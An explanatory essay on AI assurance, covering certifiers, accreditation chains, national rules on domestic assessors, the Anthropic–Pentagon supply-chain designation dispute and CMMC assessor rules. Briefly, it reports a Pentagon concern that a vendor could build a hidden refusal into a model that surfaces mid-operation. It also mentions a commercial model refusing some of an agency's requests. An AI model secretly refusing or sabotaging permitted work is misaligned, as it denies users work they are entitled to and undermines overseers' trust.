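# National accreditation requirements and the fragmentation of international AI assurance

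## What is AI assurance, and who decides which certifier counts?

AI assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated requirements. Hospitals buying software to read scans, ministries buying chatbots and armies buying targeting aids can rarely check vendors' claims themselves, so they ask for independent evidence. This usually comes from a certifier, a body that tests, audits or certifies against a published standard.

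Some governments will trust only domestic certifiers. If enough of them do, vendors will have to prove the same things to a different assessor in each country, and AI assurance could split into separate national systems. How likely this is depends on how certifiers gain trust and who ultimately decides which ones to trust.

### Testing, auditing and certifying

Testing means running the system and measuring its output. A laboratory might show a face-matching system thousands of pairs of photographs and count how often it mistakes two strangers for the same person. Certifiers have begun to sell this sort of work for AI. Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, reported in October that the British certifier BSI had opened schemes for high-risk biometric systems, the performance of large language models (the technology behind chatbots)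 and product risk management.

An audit checks an organisation's records, controls and staff against a standard. Amazon Web Services, the cloud company, went through one in November 2025, a year after it was certified for how it manages four AI services. AWS says the auditors had no findings.

Certification is the certifier's formal decision, after reviewing the audit or test results, to attest that the client meets the requirements. The Saudi state standards authority, SASO, uses AI to help validate data in its laboratories and obtained its own AI certificate from BSI, a foreign assessor.

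People in AI often use the word "audit" more loosely than this. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that look past the model to the whole system around it. They compared these with aviation audits, in which outside auditors follow a traceable process under a standard and gather evidence at the level where a fault would occur. Many so-called AI audits lack that independence, and nearly two thirds of the documents proposed an approach without applying an existing one. The formal system of certifiers exists largely to enforce conditions like those in aviation.

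A certifier can certify a product or a management system, and a buyer needs to know which. In a product certificate, the certifier attests that a specific version of a product, such as a diagnostic tool, meets certain requirements. A management-system certificate instead attests that an organisation has policies, named responsibilities and procedures for handling risk, and follows them. An organisation with an excellent management system can still release a faulty product.

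In *AI Certification*, Kuch and Kirmes match the parts of an AI system to the kinds of assessment that suit them. Both work at DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body. The numbers in the table identify standards from ISO and IEC, two Geneva-based standards organisations that publish jointly on information technology.

| What the assessor examines | Kind of assessment | Rules for the assessor |
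|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Audit of its management system | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI |
| A dataset | Inspection or testing | ISO/IEC 17020, 17025 |
| An AI model | Inspection, validation or testing | ISO/IEC 17020, 17029, 17025 |
| The whole AI system | Product certification, with later monitoring | ISO/IEC 17065 |

Kuch and Kirmes think these rules for assessors already suffice for AI, but they find no agreement on what to measure. Standards bodies have not settled how to score a dataset's bias or a model's robustness, or what score would be good enough, so two laboratories can test the same model and produce results that nobody can compare. Certifiers therefore assess a complex neural network indirectly, by assessing the organisation that runs it. For such systems, Kuch and Kirmes call management-system certificates "the only trust anchor available". They wrote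 before 2025, and BSI's scheme for language models looks like an attempt to fill the gap, but it is only one company's scheme, and there is still no agreed international method.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the people who audit it

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the management-system standard for AI. Organisations of any size that provide or use AI can adopt it. Those that do must assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems, according to Anda Bologa's summary for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold certificates.

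ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets the rules for certifiers that audit against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook for certifying management systems. NABCB, India's accreditation body for certifiers, reproduces both standards clause by clause in the checklist it gives to applicants, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

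Certification follows a three-year cycle, with a two-stage initial audit, a lighter surveillance audit in each of the next two years, and then recertification. Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection and at least one year of work involving AI. One year is a modest requirement in a field where skilled assessors are scarce. Auditors also need 24 hours of training and a record of earlier management-system audits. A certifier may not certify a client to which it has sold advice on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, and it may not outsource the audit to another firm.

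Before the audit, the certifier asks the client what confidential material it will withhold, which may include source code and raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that material. If it can't, the audit does not go ahead until the client grants access.

None of this shows a buyer how a model behaves. Auditors must determine whether the management system is effective, whether the client has identified the controls its own risk assessment calls for, and whether it has achieved the objectives set for the system. They could do all three without testing the model. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to carry a statement that it does not authorise the labelling of products, and a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 adds that a management-system audit "is not a legal compliance audit". Bologa points out that a certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers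 accurately, that nobody can misuse Claude, or that Gemini is free from bias.

A certificate's scope can also be narrow. AWS's certificate covered Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe, so a buyer of another Amazon AI service would learn little from it. The certificate has to identify the version of the "statement of applicability" it is based on, the document setting out which controls the client applies and where. A careful buyer will ask for that document too.

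The certificate is still useful because the audit team must be competent to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed, and because a company that has to show its risk records to outsiders every year has a reason to keep them. But the certificate is only evidence about the company, so anyone who needs evidence about the model has to get it from another source.

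### The chain above the certifier

A vendor pays its certifier, so somebody has to check the certifier. Accreditation bodies do this, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), DAkkS in Germany and ANAB in the United States. Accreditation formally confirms that a certifier is competent and impartial for a named task, so a certifier accredited for food safety must apply again to be accredited for AI.

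Accreditation starts with a document review. On the Indian checklist, the applicant writes which of its own documents addresses each clause, and NABCB's assessors then mark yes or no and add comments. Accreditors also observe certifiers at work, as UKAS did in Britain, the United States, China and India during its pilot for ISO/IEC 42001. The first group had seven certifiers, and twelve more followed.

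Accreditation bodies in turn check one another through peer evaluation, which APAC (2026), the Asia-Pacific group of accreditors, defines as a structured evaluation of an accreditation body by representatives of other accreditation bodies. The evaluators apply ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for running such a body. *Peer Evaluators*, published by IAAC, the equivalent group for the Americas, describes how they read the accreditor's documents, watch its assessors work on site, and examine how it reached its decisions. UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, is evaluated every four years by a multinational team of more than ten people who spend at least a week on site, according to its *International recognition and the global accreditation network*. The regional groups go through a similar evaluation, also every four years.

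Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) is at the top of the accreditation hierarchy. It began full operations on 1 January 2026, replacing the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), which dealt with laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which dealt with certifiers. It has 126 accreditation bodies as full members, according to European Accreditation's *Global ACI Recognition*. Accreditation bodies that pass peer evaluation can sign Global ACI's Multilateral Recognition Arrangement, which replaces the separate ILAC and IAF arrangements. Each signatory treats accreditation by the others as equivalent to its own. The arrangement has eleven scopes, including testing laboratories, product certifiers and management-system certifiers. The move from the old bodies is still under way. DAkkS joined only in September 2026 (Global ACI, 2026),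 and the common recognition mark has a target launch date of 1 May 2027.

Peer evaluation lets countries rely on each other's accreditors, so nobody in Seoul has to inspect a laboratory in Bern if the Korean and Swiss accreditors have satisfied the same group of peers. But peer evaluators examine accreditors, accreditors examine certifiers, and certifiers examine companies, so neither the evaluators nor the accreditors examine the AI systems themselves.

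### One certificate, from the bottom up

On 21 May 2026, the certifier BSI announced that Accelleo, a British company that supplies AI to the defence sector, had met ISO/IEC 42001 (*Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification*, 2026). Three national bodies had by then accredited BSI for this standard, so a buyer who wants to know which accreditation covers the certificate can look for the accreditor's symbol on it or ask BSI.

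Accelleo is the vendor and BSI is the certifier. UKAS accredited BSI for ISO/IEC 42001, the first accreditation it had granted for the standard. BSI (2025) announced this on 17 November 2025, though accounts often date it to January 2026, when BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) reported it. According to UKAS, the accreditation followed a detailed assessment of BSI's technical capability and management system, during and after the pilot. UKAS last passed a full peer evaluation in November 2024, under the European group of accreditors, which belongs to Global ACI. UKAS is also a signatory to the worldwide arrangement.

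A buyer abroad can therefore trace an unbroken chain from Accelleo to an organisation with members in most of the world, but two of the links are weaker than they look. The peer evaluators' general approval of how UKAS works predates its first accreditation for AI management systems. Their last full evaluation took place a year before that accreditation, and the next is not due until November 2028. They returned in January 2026, but to consider an extension into biobanking.

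The arrangement's coverage of AI is also weak. Global ACI recognises management-system certification as a broad scope, and its members add particular standards as sub-scopes, one at a time. In December 2024, for example, IAF members agreed to add the standards for anti-bribery and compliance management (IAF, 2025). ANAB, the American accreditor, lists its recognised sub-scopes in *International Recognition*. The list includes quality, information security, medical devices and energy, but not ISO/IEC 42001 or 42006. This is only one accreditor's list, but it suggests that recognition of AI certificates currently relies on the general scope.

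Although the accreditation world's slogan is "accredited once, accepted everywhere", BSI went to the Dutch accreditor, then the British one, then the American one, ANAB, for the same standard. BSI (2026) explained that accreditation from ANAB would give the US market confidence. Certifiers may have other reasons for collecting accreditations, such as marketing, but they would be unlikely to bother if their customers didn't care which country's accreditor had checked them.

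### Why accreditation is not enough

The signatories to the recognition arrangement are accreditation bodies, which can promise to treat each other's work as equivalent but can't oblige a health ministry or a defence procurement office to accept a foreign certificate. Careful official descriptions reflect this limit. *The accreditation network*, from the Swiss Accreditation Service, states only that a Swiss test report "can be accepted" in South Korea or the United States without further testing.

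In April 2026, Global ACI wrote to regulators to ask for that acceptance. Its letter, *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), offers a model clause for laws, specifications and procurement documents. A government that adopts the clause agrees to accept results from any certifier whose accreditor has signed the arrangement, for the relevant standard and scope. Without this clause or a similar one, it has made no such commitment.

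Many governments make a further decision, called designation, on whether a particular certifier's results count under their laws or contracts. According to its November 2025 announcement, BSI was already accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 and was being evaluated for both "accreditation and designation" as a notified body, the EU's term for a certifier that a member state has designated to assess products under EU law.

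Nationality enters at designation. Accreditors ask whether a certifier is competent and impartial, and the sources of bias that ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists run from ownership and finances to sales commissions. The certifier's country is not among them. A government can add it, and since "national" may refer to several different things, rules that sound alike can have quite different effects. A rule can fix any of these:

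- The vendor. A vendor-origin rule concerns the nationality of the AI product or its maker. It can shut a product out however good the certificate is.
- The assessor's location. The certifier must have an office or laboratory in the country, or do the work there. A foreign firm can comply by opening a branch. Remote auditing, which ISO/IEC 42006 permits after a documented analysis of the risks, makes this harder to pin down.
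- The assessor's ownership. A local subsidiary of a foreign group passes a location rule and fails an ownership rule. TUV UK Limited, in the first UKAS group, is the British arm of a German company.
- The accreditor. The certifier may come from anywhere, provided that the home accreditation body has approved it. Schellman, an American firm, was in the same UKAS group.
- The staff. The individual auditors must be citizens or hold a security clearance. Certifiers may hire outside auditors as individuals, so a domestically owned firm can still send a foreigner.
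- The evidence. Records, source code and test data must stay in the country. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1 a certifier that has to release confidential information by law must notify the client, unless the law forbids that as well.

A domestic certifier requirement can be a rule about location, ownership, accreditor or staff. A foreign certifier can meet some of these rules with money and time, for example by renting an office or applying to another accreditor, but it cannot change its owners without ceasing to be the same company. So when a government says it wants a "national" assessor, it matters which of these rules it has adopted.

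### What counts as fragmentation

Fragmentation means that evidence accepted in one country must be produced again in another. A vendor-origin rule is not fragmentation in this sense, because it excludes a product outright and a second audit would not help. Nor are BSI's three accreditations, which burden BSI and its accreditors but could still let a client go through one audit and use the result in three markets. Global ACI signed an agreement with IEC in November 2026 that encourages joint assessments, partly to reduce this kind of duplication (Global ACI, 2026).

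Two countries may also require assessors to check different things, in which case the second assessment produces new evidence. In July 2026, the European standards bodies published a standard on how providers of high-risk AI systems organise their quality controls under the EU's AI Act. Bologa notes that it overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001 but cannot replace it, and expects companies to adopt both, which large firms can manage but small ones may not. Only the overlap counts as fragmentation, and only when a second assessor reviews the same records because the buyer will not accept the first assessor's findings.

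The accreditation rules don't force vendors to repeat assessments. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier may take account of another certifier's certificate and audits if it obtains the reports and the record of corrective actions and justifies any change to its own audit programme. ISO/IEC 42006 allows a certifier to combine an AI audit with audits of other management systems. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs a consortium of accreditors, certifiers and standards bodies set up to promote common AI assurance, argues that international standards and recognised accreditation will help avoid the patchwork that purely national approaches would produce. The consortium's members earn money from that system, which is a reason for some caution, but he is right that the means of reusing evidence already exist. Where a vendor has to repeat the work anyway, the duplication can be measured in assessor days and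 test runs spent on questions that a competent assessor elsewhere has already answered.

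## Why would a state insist on a certifier of its own?

A government can make five arguments for allowing only domestic certifiers. A foreign certifier would learn its secrets, might take orders from another government, would be hard to sue, and wouldn't know local conditions, and relying on foreign certifiers would leave the country without people who can do the job. All five arguments are reasonable, but they call for different rules. "National" can refer to the certifier's location, owners, accreditor or staff, and a rule that addresses one concern may do nothing about another.

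Intelligence agencies have the best case for keeping assessment at home. Powell and Oswald (2024) advise British agencies on how to judge AI built by outside firms in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, a report for CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre. Between June and September 2023 they reviewed the literature, interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia, and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives, so their evidence is mostly what practitioners thought in 2023. They illustrated their framework with hypothetical cases and wanted agencies to try it on real ones.

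Powell and Oswald recommended that the supplier and the agency together fill in a "system card", which collects evidence on a system's legal basis, supply chain, performance, security and ethics. Reviewers at the agency would then decide whether the evidence is good enough. They also recommended that agencies build a list of approved assurance techniques, train their reviewers, and write contracts that oblige suppliers to disclose what reviewers need. None of the five headline recommendations concerns a certifier's nationality, partly because the agency judges the evidence itself, so the assessment is already domestic. But the evidence can come from anywhere. Writing four years after Britain left the EU, Powell and Oswald thought it likely that suppliers would hand over assessments done under the EU's AI Act.

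### Secrecy

An assessor may see a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), the classified task it performs, or patient records. It may also list unfixed weaknesses, which an attacker could use almost as instructions. A confidentiality clause gives a state little protection, because damages cannot undo a disclosure to a foreign intelligence service.

Rules about staff best address the worry about who learns sensitive information, because the government can vet individual auditors and prosecute those who leak. Requiring records to stay in the country also helps. Ownership matters if the certifier copies its findings to a head office abroad, which is one reason for defence buyers to check an assessor's owners as well as its staff. The accreditor's nationality hardly matters, though accreditors do observe some audits.

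Testing on the buyer's own premises reduces the problem further. The Pentagon used a special version of Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit between the two, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested each new model before use. Anthropic did not run or supervise the tests and could not see what the military typed into the model. A buyer that can keep its secrets from the company that built the model can keep most of them from an auditor.

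Powell and Oswald's interviewees wanted similar arrangements, with visits to suppliers' sites and security-cleared contacts inside the supplier. Contracts could also provide for audits and spot-checks, including by an independent third party, and for a trusted outsider to hold the supplier's intellectual property in escrow. With cleared staff and on-site testing, a foreign-owned certifier keeps only the information its auditors remember. That should be enough protection for most civilian systems. For a weapon, the auditors may remember enough to reveal the whole secret, in which case a government has good grounds to insist on using its own people.

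### Orders from a foreign government

A foreign certifier's government could order it to hide a flaw that the government's spies could use, or to hand over what it found. Even an honest certifier would be legally bound to comply. Accreditation would not catch this, because accreditors check for competence and impartiality, and a secret order need not leave any trace in the files they read. Certifiers must normally tell clients about forced disclosures, but not where the law forbids it.

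It is hard to know how often governments order certifiers to deceive foreign clients, because a successful order would stay secret. But governments do pressure their AI companies. In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions on use. He did not carry out the threat, and pressing a vendor over its product is quite different from telling a certifier to deceive a foreign client, but an allied defence ministry would still be right to take note.

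Only a rule about ownership deals with this worry directly. An office in the buyer's capital makes little difference, because an order to a parent company can reach its subsidiaries.

Leaked findings and hidden flaws need different remedies. A foreign firm can hand over only what it holds, so having cleared staff test on site prevents most leaks. A buyer can catch falsified results by repeating some of the tests. Suppose a foreign laboratory ran 1,000 tests and, under orders, falsified 20 of the results. If the buyer repeats 50 tests chosen at random, it has about a 64% chance of repeating at least one with a falsified result. With 150 tests, the chance is about 96%.

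Repeating a certifier's tests works less well for AI than for steel. Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so a mismatch may not mean the certifier falsified its results, and the buyer may have to run each test several times. Worse, a certifier can hide a flaw without falsifying anything, by leaving out the test that would reveal it. Repeating the other tests won't reveal the flaw, so the buyer has to write some tests of its own and keep them secret until it runs them.

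Domestic ownership of the certifier is worth insisting on where the buyer has a specific reason to fear the certifier's home state and can't check the results itself. Any government can give orders to its own certifiers, so if that possibility were reason enough, no country should accept a certificate from any other, including its closest allies. If the vendor is foreign too, its government can put pressure on the vendor directly, whoever does the assessment.

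### Someone to hold responsible

If a domestic certifier negligently passes a dangerous system, a court can order it to produce its files and pay damages, and a regulator can stop it from working. A foreign firm with no assets in the country may be able to ignore such orders. Assessors who expect to answer for their work also have a reason to take care.

If a state worries that it couldn't hold a certifier liable, a location rule is enough. The certifier needs a legal entity in the country with money or insurance behind it, and its ownership matters little. Security clearance and repeated tests don't help with this worry, but a contract can. One of Powell and Oswald's interviewees said that "contract is king", and the clauses Powell and Oswald suggest include duties to report and fix faults and to preserve a snapshot of the system when harm occurs. A foreign certifier could accept the jurisdiction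 of the buyer's courts and post a bond.

Jurisdiction over a certifier also provides less accountability than it seems to. A court can only hold a certifier to what it certified, and a management-system certificate does not certify that the model works, so a judge with full power over the certifier could still find that it had broken no duty. In-house assessors are no easier to hold accountable. Powell and Oswald report that approvers may be reluctant to take final responsibility for a model when no one person understands the whole system. A state that wants accountability would do better to make certifiers attest to something specific about the product than to worry about where they are registered.

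### Local conditions

A foreign assessor may not know which questions to ask about an AI system's use in another country. A model that works well in English may fail in Welsh. A diagnostic tool that is accurate for the patients in its training data can be unreliable for a population with a different mix of ages and diseases. Countries also differ in their surveillance laws and in the adversaries their systems have to withstand.

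This is a strong argument for testing under local conditions. Powell and Oswald reach the same conclusion about security agencies, which will usually have to run their own performance tests because a supplier cannot fully reproduce the setting where the agency will use the system. But the argument is weak support for any rule about nationality. The assessor needs local data and people who know the local law and language, and a foreign firm can hire those people, while a domestic firm without them will do a poor job.

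The California court's order contains a small example. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government so the agency could use the model in a way that suited its mission. Although the vendor and buyer were both American, the system fit poorly because the agency was using a general product for specialised work.

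Local tests of this kind produce new evidence, so they don't count as fragmentation. A government can accept general test results from abroad and add only the tests that depend on its own language, law, population and enemies. Testers need security clearance only where the threat itself is secret. The government duplicates work when it has a domestic firm repeat the general tests.

### Keeping the skill

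A country that buys all its assessments abroad will eventually have nobody who can read them critically. Its officials won't know which tests to ask for, whether a result is surprising, or when a certifier is claiming more than its tests show. They may discover this only after something like an accident or a quarrel with the country that used to do the work. This is the most persuasive of the five arguments because the remedies for the other worries also depend on this skill. Somebody has to write the secret tests and decide which results to check.

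The skill already appears to be in short supply. Several people interviewed for Powell and Oswald's *AI Assurance for UK National Security* (2024) said that government buyers of AI don't know enough to judge it, and one called ignorance in the defence and security sector the biggest limit on buying effective systems. In their summary for policymakers, Powell and Oswald warn that assurance can easily become a rubber-stamping exercise if buyers don't scrutinise it properly.

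A state that wants local expertise needs experienced assessors living in the country, so a rule about where certifiers' staff are based would fit that aim. It matters little who owns the certifier or which accreditor approved it. Requiring a domestic certifier is an odd way to get those assessors. It creates demand for them without training any, and where skilled people are scarce it may take up their time repeating work that a competent laboratory abroad has already done. It also places the expertise in a private firm, while the official who reads the certificate may know no more than before.

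Powell and Oswald would instead have government centres of AI expertise, such as the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), support the security departments. They warn that an in-house assessor also risks "marking your own homework favourably", and suggest seconding people from industry as one check. Repeating a sample of foreign tests would work as well as a full domestic assessment for most purposes, and perhaps better, because officials would learn how to find mistakes in other people's work.

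### Distrust of a domestic vendor

All five arguments assume that a government can trust domestic firms more than foreign ones. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic is a vendor, not a certifier, but its case is the clearest recent test of whether being domestic is enough for a government to trust a firm.

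Anthropic appeared to meet any requirement a nationality rule could impose. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had given it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude had passed the government's most demanding cloud security checks for unclassified work. The dispute was over contract terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. After Anthropic refused a final demand in February, Hegseth designated it under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both decisions in court.

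The government's case is stronger than the insults that accompanied it. A large AI model is a black box, and its maker trains every new version. A military that wants to stay up to date must keep taking new versions from a company with firm views about how armies should behave, and that company could build in a refusal that nobody notices until the middle of an operation. Officials also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic replied that this was a misunderstanding, that it could not reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it, and that its two restrictions were openly written into the contract. Its lawyer argued in May that the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*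 (2026).

On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on the first designation. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, which left only its claim that it could not trust the company. The judge found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them in public. She also held that the 2010 law in question covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and that Anthropic was not an adversary. The day after the formal designation, a senior government official had emailed Anthropic about a new contract to say "we are very close here", which weakened the government's case.

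The federal appeals court in Washington, however, ruled against Anthropic on 25 September, by two votes to one. It was reviewing the second designation, made under a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, the majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. It said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, which concerned a narrower definition. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had aimed the 2018 law at deceit and subversion, not at a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly.

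Only one of the two designations still stands, at least for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Whichever court is right, a rule requiring domestic vendors would not have excluded Anthropic. The Pentagon objected to who controls the next version of the model and on what terms, and a foreign vendor that accepted the Pentagon's terms would not have prompted that objection. The lesson for certifiers is less direct, but a government can also put pressure on a domestic certifier whose findings it may not like. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. A certifier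 that depends on one ministry for its income might feel similar pressure to pass a system the ministry wants.

### Security or protection?

Requiring a domestic certifier also makes money for domestic firms. Local certifiers collect the fees, and local vendors gain because a foreign rival must pay and wait for a second assessment, and may have to show its source code to a firm that also works for its competitors. Officials can want these benefits and sincerely worry about security at the same time, so asking about their motives isn't very useful.

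One way to test a state's reason for requiring a domestic certifier is to ask whether the rule still applies when the risk is met by other means. Suppose a health ministry accepts only domestically owned certifiers and gives patient privacy as the reason. A foreign certifier offers to use vetted local staff, test on the hospital's own computers and take no data away. If the ministry agrees, privacy was probably the real concern. If it refuses and can't name a remaining risk, the rule serves some other purpose. It also helps to check which certifiers the rule admits. If it admits a domestically owned certifier that stores patient records on servers abroad, it is poorly designed to protect privacy, because that certifier poses the same risk the ministry described.

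American law contains something close to this test. Before excluding a supplier under the 2010 law, the defence secretary must state in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Hegseth stated this in his letter to Anthropic, but the California court found nothing in the record about which measures he had considered. The record also didn't explain why the Pentagon's tests of each new model would fail to catch hidden biases. The exclusion stayed in force even though there seemed to be another way to address the stated risk, and the court concluded that the real reason was retaliation. Failing the test therefore casts doubt on the stated reason, but it doesn't prove protectionism.

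The appeals court was easier to satisfy. It thought Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay, cost and uncertainty of examining every use of Claude by every major contractor. This is a government's best argument for a blanket rule, and it applies to certifiers too. A blanket rule is easy to administer, while checking each foreign firm's safeguards takes time and skilled people. The argument is fair when the ministry would have to pay for the checks, but much weaker when the foreign certifier offers to pay.

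A foreign certifier may also struggle to get any court to apply the test. The 2010 law omits the usual hearing before exclusion, and the California judge presumed this was because most hostile adversaries are foreign and lack due process rights. Trade agreements usually contain exceptions for national security, and governments prefer to decide for themselves when these apply. A government that wants others to believe its security reasons can write the test into the rule by naming the risk, listing the safeguards that would address it, and admitting any certifier that adopts them.

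## What do defence buyers require, and does an ally's certificate count?

Defence ministries have the best reasons to insist on their own assessors. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has written detailed rules on who may carry out assessments under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme for checking that suppliers protect the sensitive information the department shares with them.

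CMMC certifies a contractor's information security, not its AI models, so a company could hold the highest CMMC status and still sell targeting software that mistakes buses for tanks. But anyone who sets up a defence scheme for AI will have to decide, as the Pentagon did for CMMC, who may assess a supplier and whether an ally's certificate counts.

### What CMMC checks

Since 2016 the Pentagon has required contractors that hold sensitive information to meet 110 security requirements written by NIST, the US standards agency. In 2019 the Pentagon's Inspector General found that contractors did not apply them consistently. Congress then ordered the department to build a framework to fix this, and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) followed in 2020. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity*, a March 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes three CMMC levels, which depend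 on how sensitive the information is.

| Level | Information the contractor holds | Security requirements | Assessor in the original plan | Assessor since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An approved outside assessor every three years if the information is defence-related, otherwise the contractor | The contractor, every three years |
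| 3 | Controlled information tied to critical programmes | 134 | The Pentagon's own assessors, every three years | None, as the Pentagon has dropped this level for now |

Controlled unclassified information is information that law or policy requires agencies to protect even though it isn't secret. Technical data about a weapon is a typical example. The company must affirm every year that it still complies, whoever does the assessment.

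Certifiers, known in CMMC as third-party assessment organisations (C3PAOs), first become involved at Level 2. The Pentagon planned to start requiring their certificates widely in Phase II of the programme, from 10 November 2026.

### Who may be an assessor

*CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)*, 32 CFR 170.9 in the US eCFR, sets the conditions for C3PAOs and has no clause requiring an assessor to be American or to have an office in the United States. Instead, the Pentagon screens the firm's owners and staff, and leaves accreditation to a single body.

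A C3PAO must declare its foreign interests on a standard form when the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency asks, and undergo a national security review. The CMMC programme office then decides whether the firm is eligible. If the declared interests change, the firm has 15 business days to report it and can lose its authorisation as a result. Section 170.9 does not cap foreign ownership, so an assessor with a German parent company could pass if the reviewers saw no unacceptable risk.

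Everyone at the firm who takes part in an assessment undergoes a Tier 3 background investigation, which the US government uses for posts of moderate risk. Passing it does not give them a security clearance. People who are ineligible, as many foreign nationals would be, must meet an equivalent standard that the Pentagon defines.

Only The Cyber AB, a private body working under a no-cost contract with the Pentagon, can authorise a C3PAO. A certifier that the British or German accreditor has already approved as an inspection body still has to apply to it. New C3PAOs have 27 months to comply with ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, so an experienced European firm might meet that standard years before some of its American competitors and still have to wait behind them for authorisation.

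Assessors from the Pentagon's Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC) also examine each candidate's network against the same 110 requirements that the candidate will later check at its clients. Once authorised, a C3PAO must keep its documents in English, upload its reports to a Pentagon database and hold its records for six years.

The conditions fit the risks fairly well. Background checks and a secure network guard against leaks, and the ownership review addresses the risk of a foreign government giving the firm orders. Because officials decide case by case, they can admit a harmless foreign firm that a flat ban would exclude. The firm can't be sure of the decision in advance, but it learns the outcome before DIBCAC examines its network.

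### Foreign assessors under American rules

The Pentagon lets foreign firms apply to join its own scheme rather than accepting certificates from its allies' schemes. This makes sense for the Pentagon because much of the information is American, the reports all arrive in one format, and nobody has to judge whether each allied scheme is good enough. But suppliers abroad may need an American certificate even if they already hold a good one from their own government's scheme.

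Canada's scheme is a good example because it is so similar. The Canadian Program for Cyber Security Certification, launched in March 2025, also has three levels. Suppliers assess themselves at Level 1, a certifier accredited by the Standards Council of Canada assesses them at Level 2, and the Department of National Defence assesses them at Level 3.

The Canadian and American requirements come from the same NIST publication, but Canada adapted the third revision, issued in May 2024, while CMMC still uses the second. Moving CMMC to the third revision would be slow. Officials at The Cyber AB and its training arm told GAO that they might need up to a year to update courses and exams once the Pentagon had settled new rules.

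Suppose a Canadian firm makes parts for Canadian and American fighter jets. Under the original American plan, a C3PAO would have examined its network for the Pentagon, and a Canadian-accredited certifier would have examined the same network for Ottawa, asking mostly the same questions. This duplication is fragmentation in the strict sense. A certifier with both approvals could combine the visits and save the supplier some time, but it would first have to satisfy The Cyber AB and the Standards Council separately.

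Governments have come closer to working together than certifiers have. The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA)'s *International Joint Assessment Business Rules* (December 2025) allow assessors from an allied government to join DCMA's DIBCAC when it examines a foreign contractor or a foreign firm that wants to become a C3PAO.

An allied assessor must be a government employee, or the equivalent of a cleared contractor working directly for the government, and needs the same training as DIBCAC's staff. The US takes the ally's word that its assessors qualify, with the ally's leadership signing the training forms and confirming the assessors every year. But DIBCAC leads every joint assessment and needs at least 90 days' notice to arrange one. The allied assessors hand over their notes in English, and the ally supplies the interpreter. DIBCAC's lead assessor has the final say on whether the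 company meets each requirement, and is the only person who enters results in the Pentagon's databases.

A joint assessment covers compliance with American requirements only. The ally helps decide appeals and receives a copy of the report, so it could use the findings as evidence under its own scheme. The procedure does not provide for an ally to lead the assessment and the Pentagon to accept the result.

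### About 100 assessors for 100,000 firms

The Cyber AB had authorised 92 C3PAOs by December 2025, according to GAO. Another 14 had passed DIBCAC's assessment and were waiting for authorisation, and 14 more were waiting to be assessed. By May 2026 there were 103 authorised C3PAOs (Host, 2026, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*). The Pentagon has about 200,000 suppliers, and roughly half were supposed to reach Level 2. Payam Pourkhomami, who runs the contractor OSIbeyond, told Host that about 1% of those had done so.

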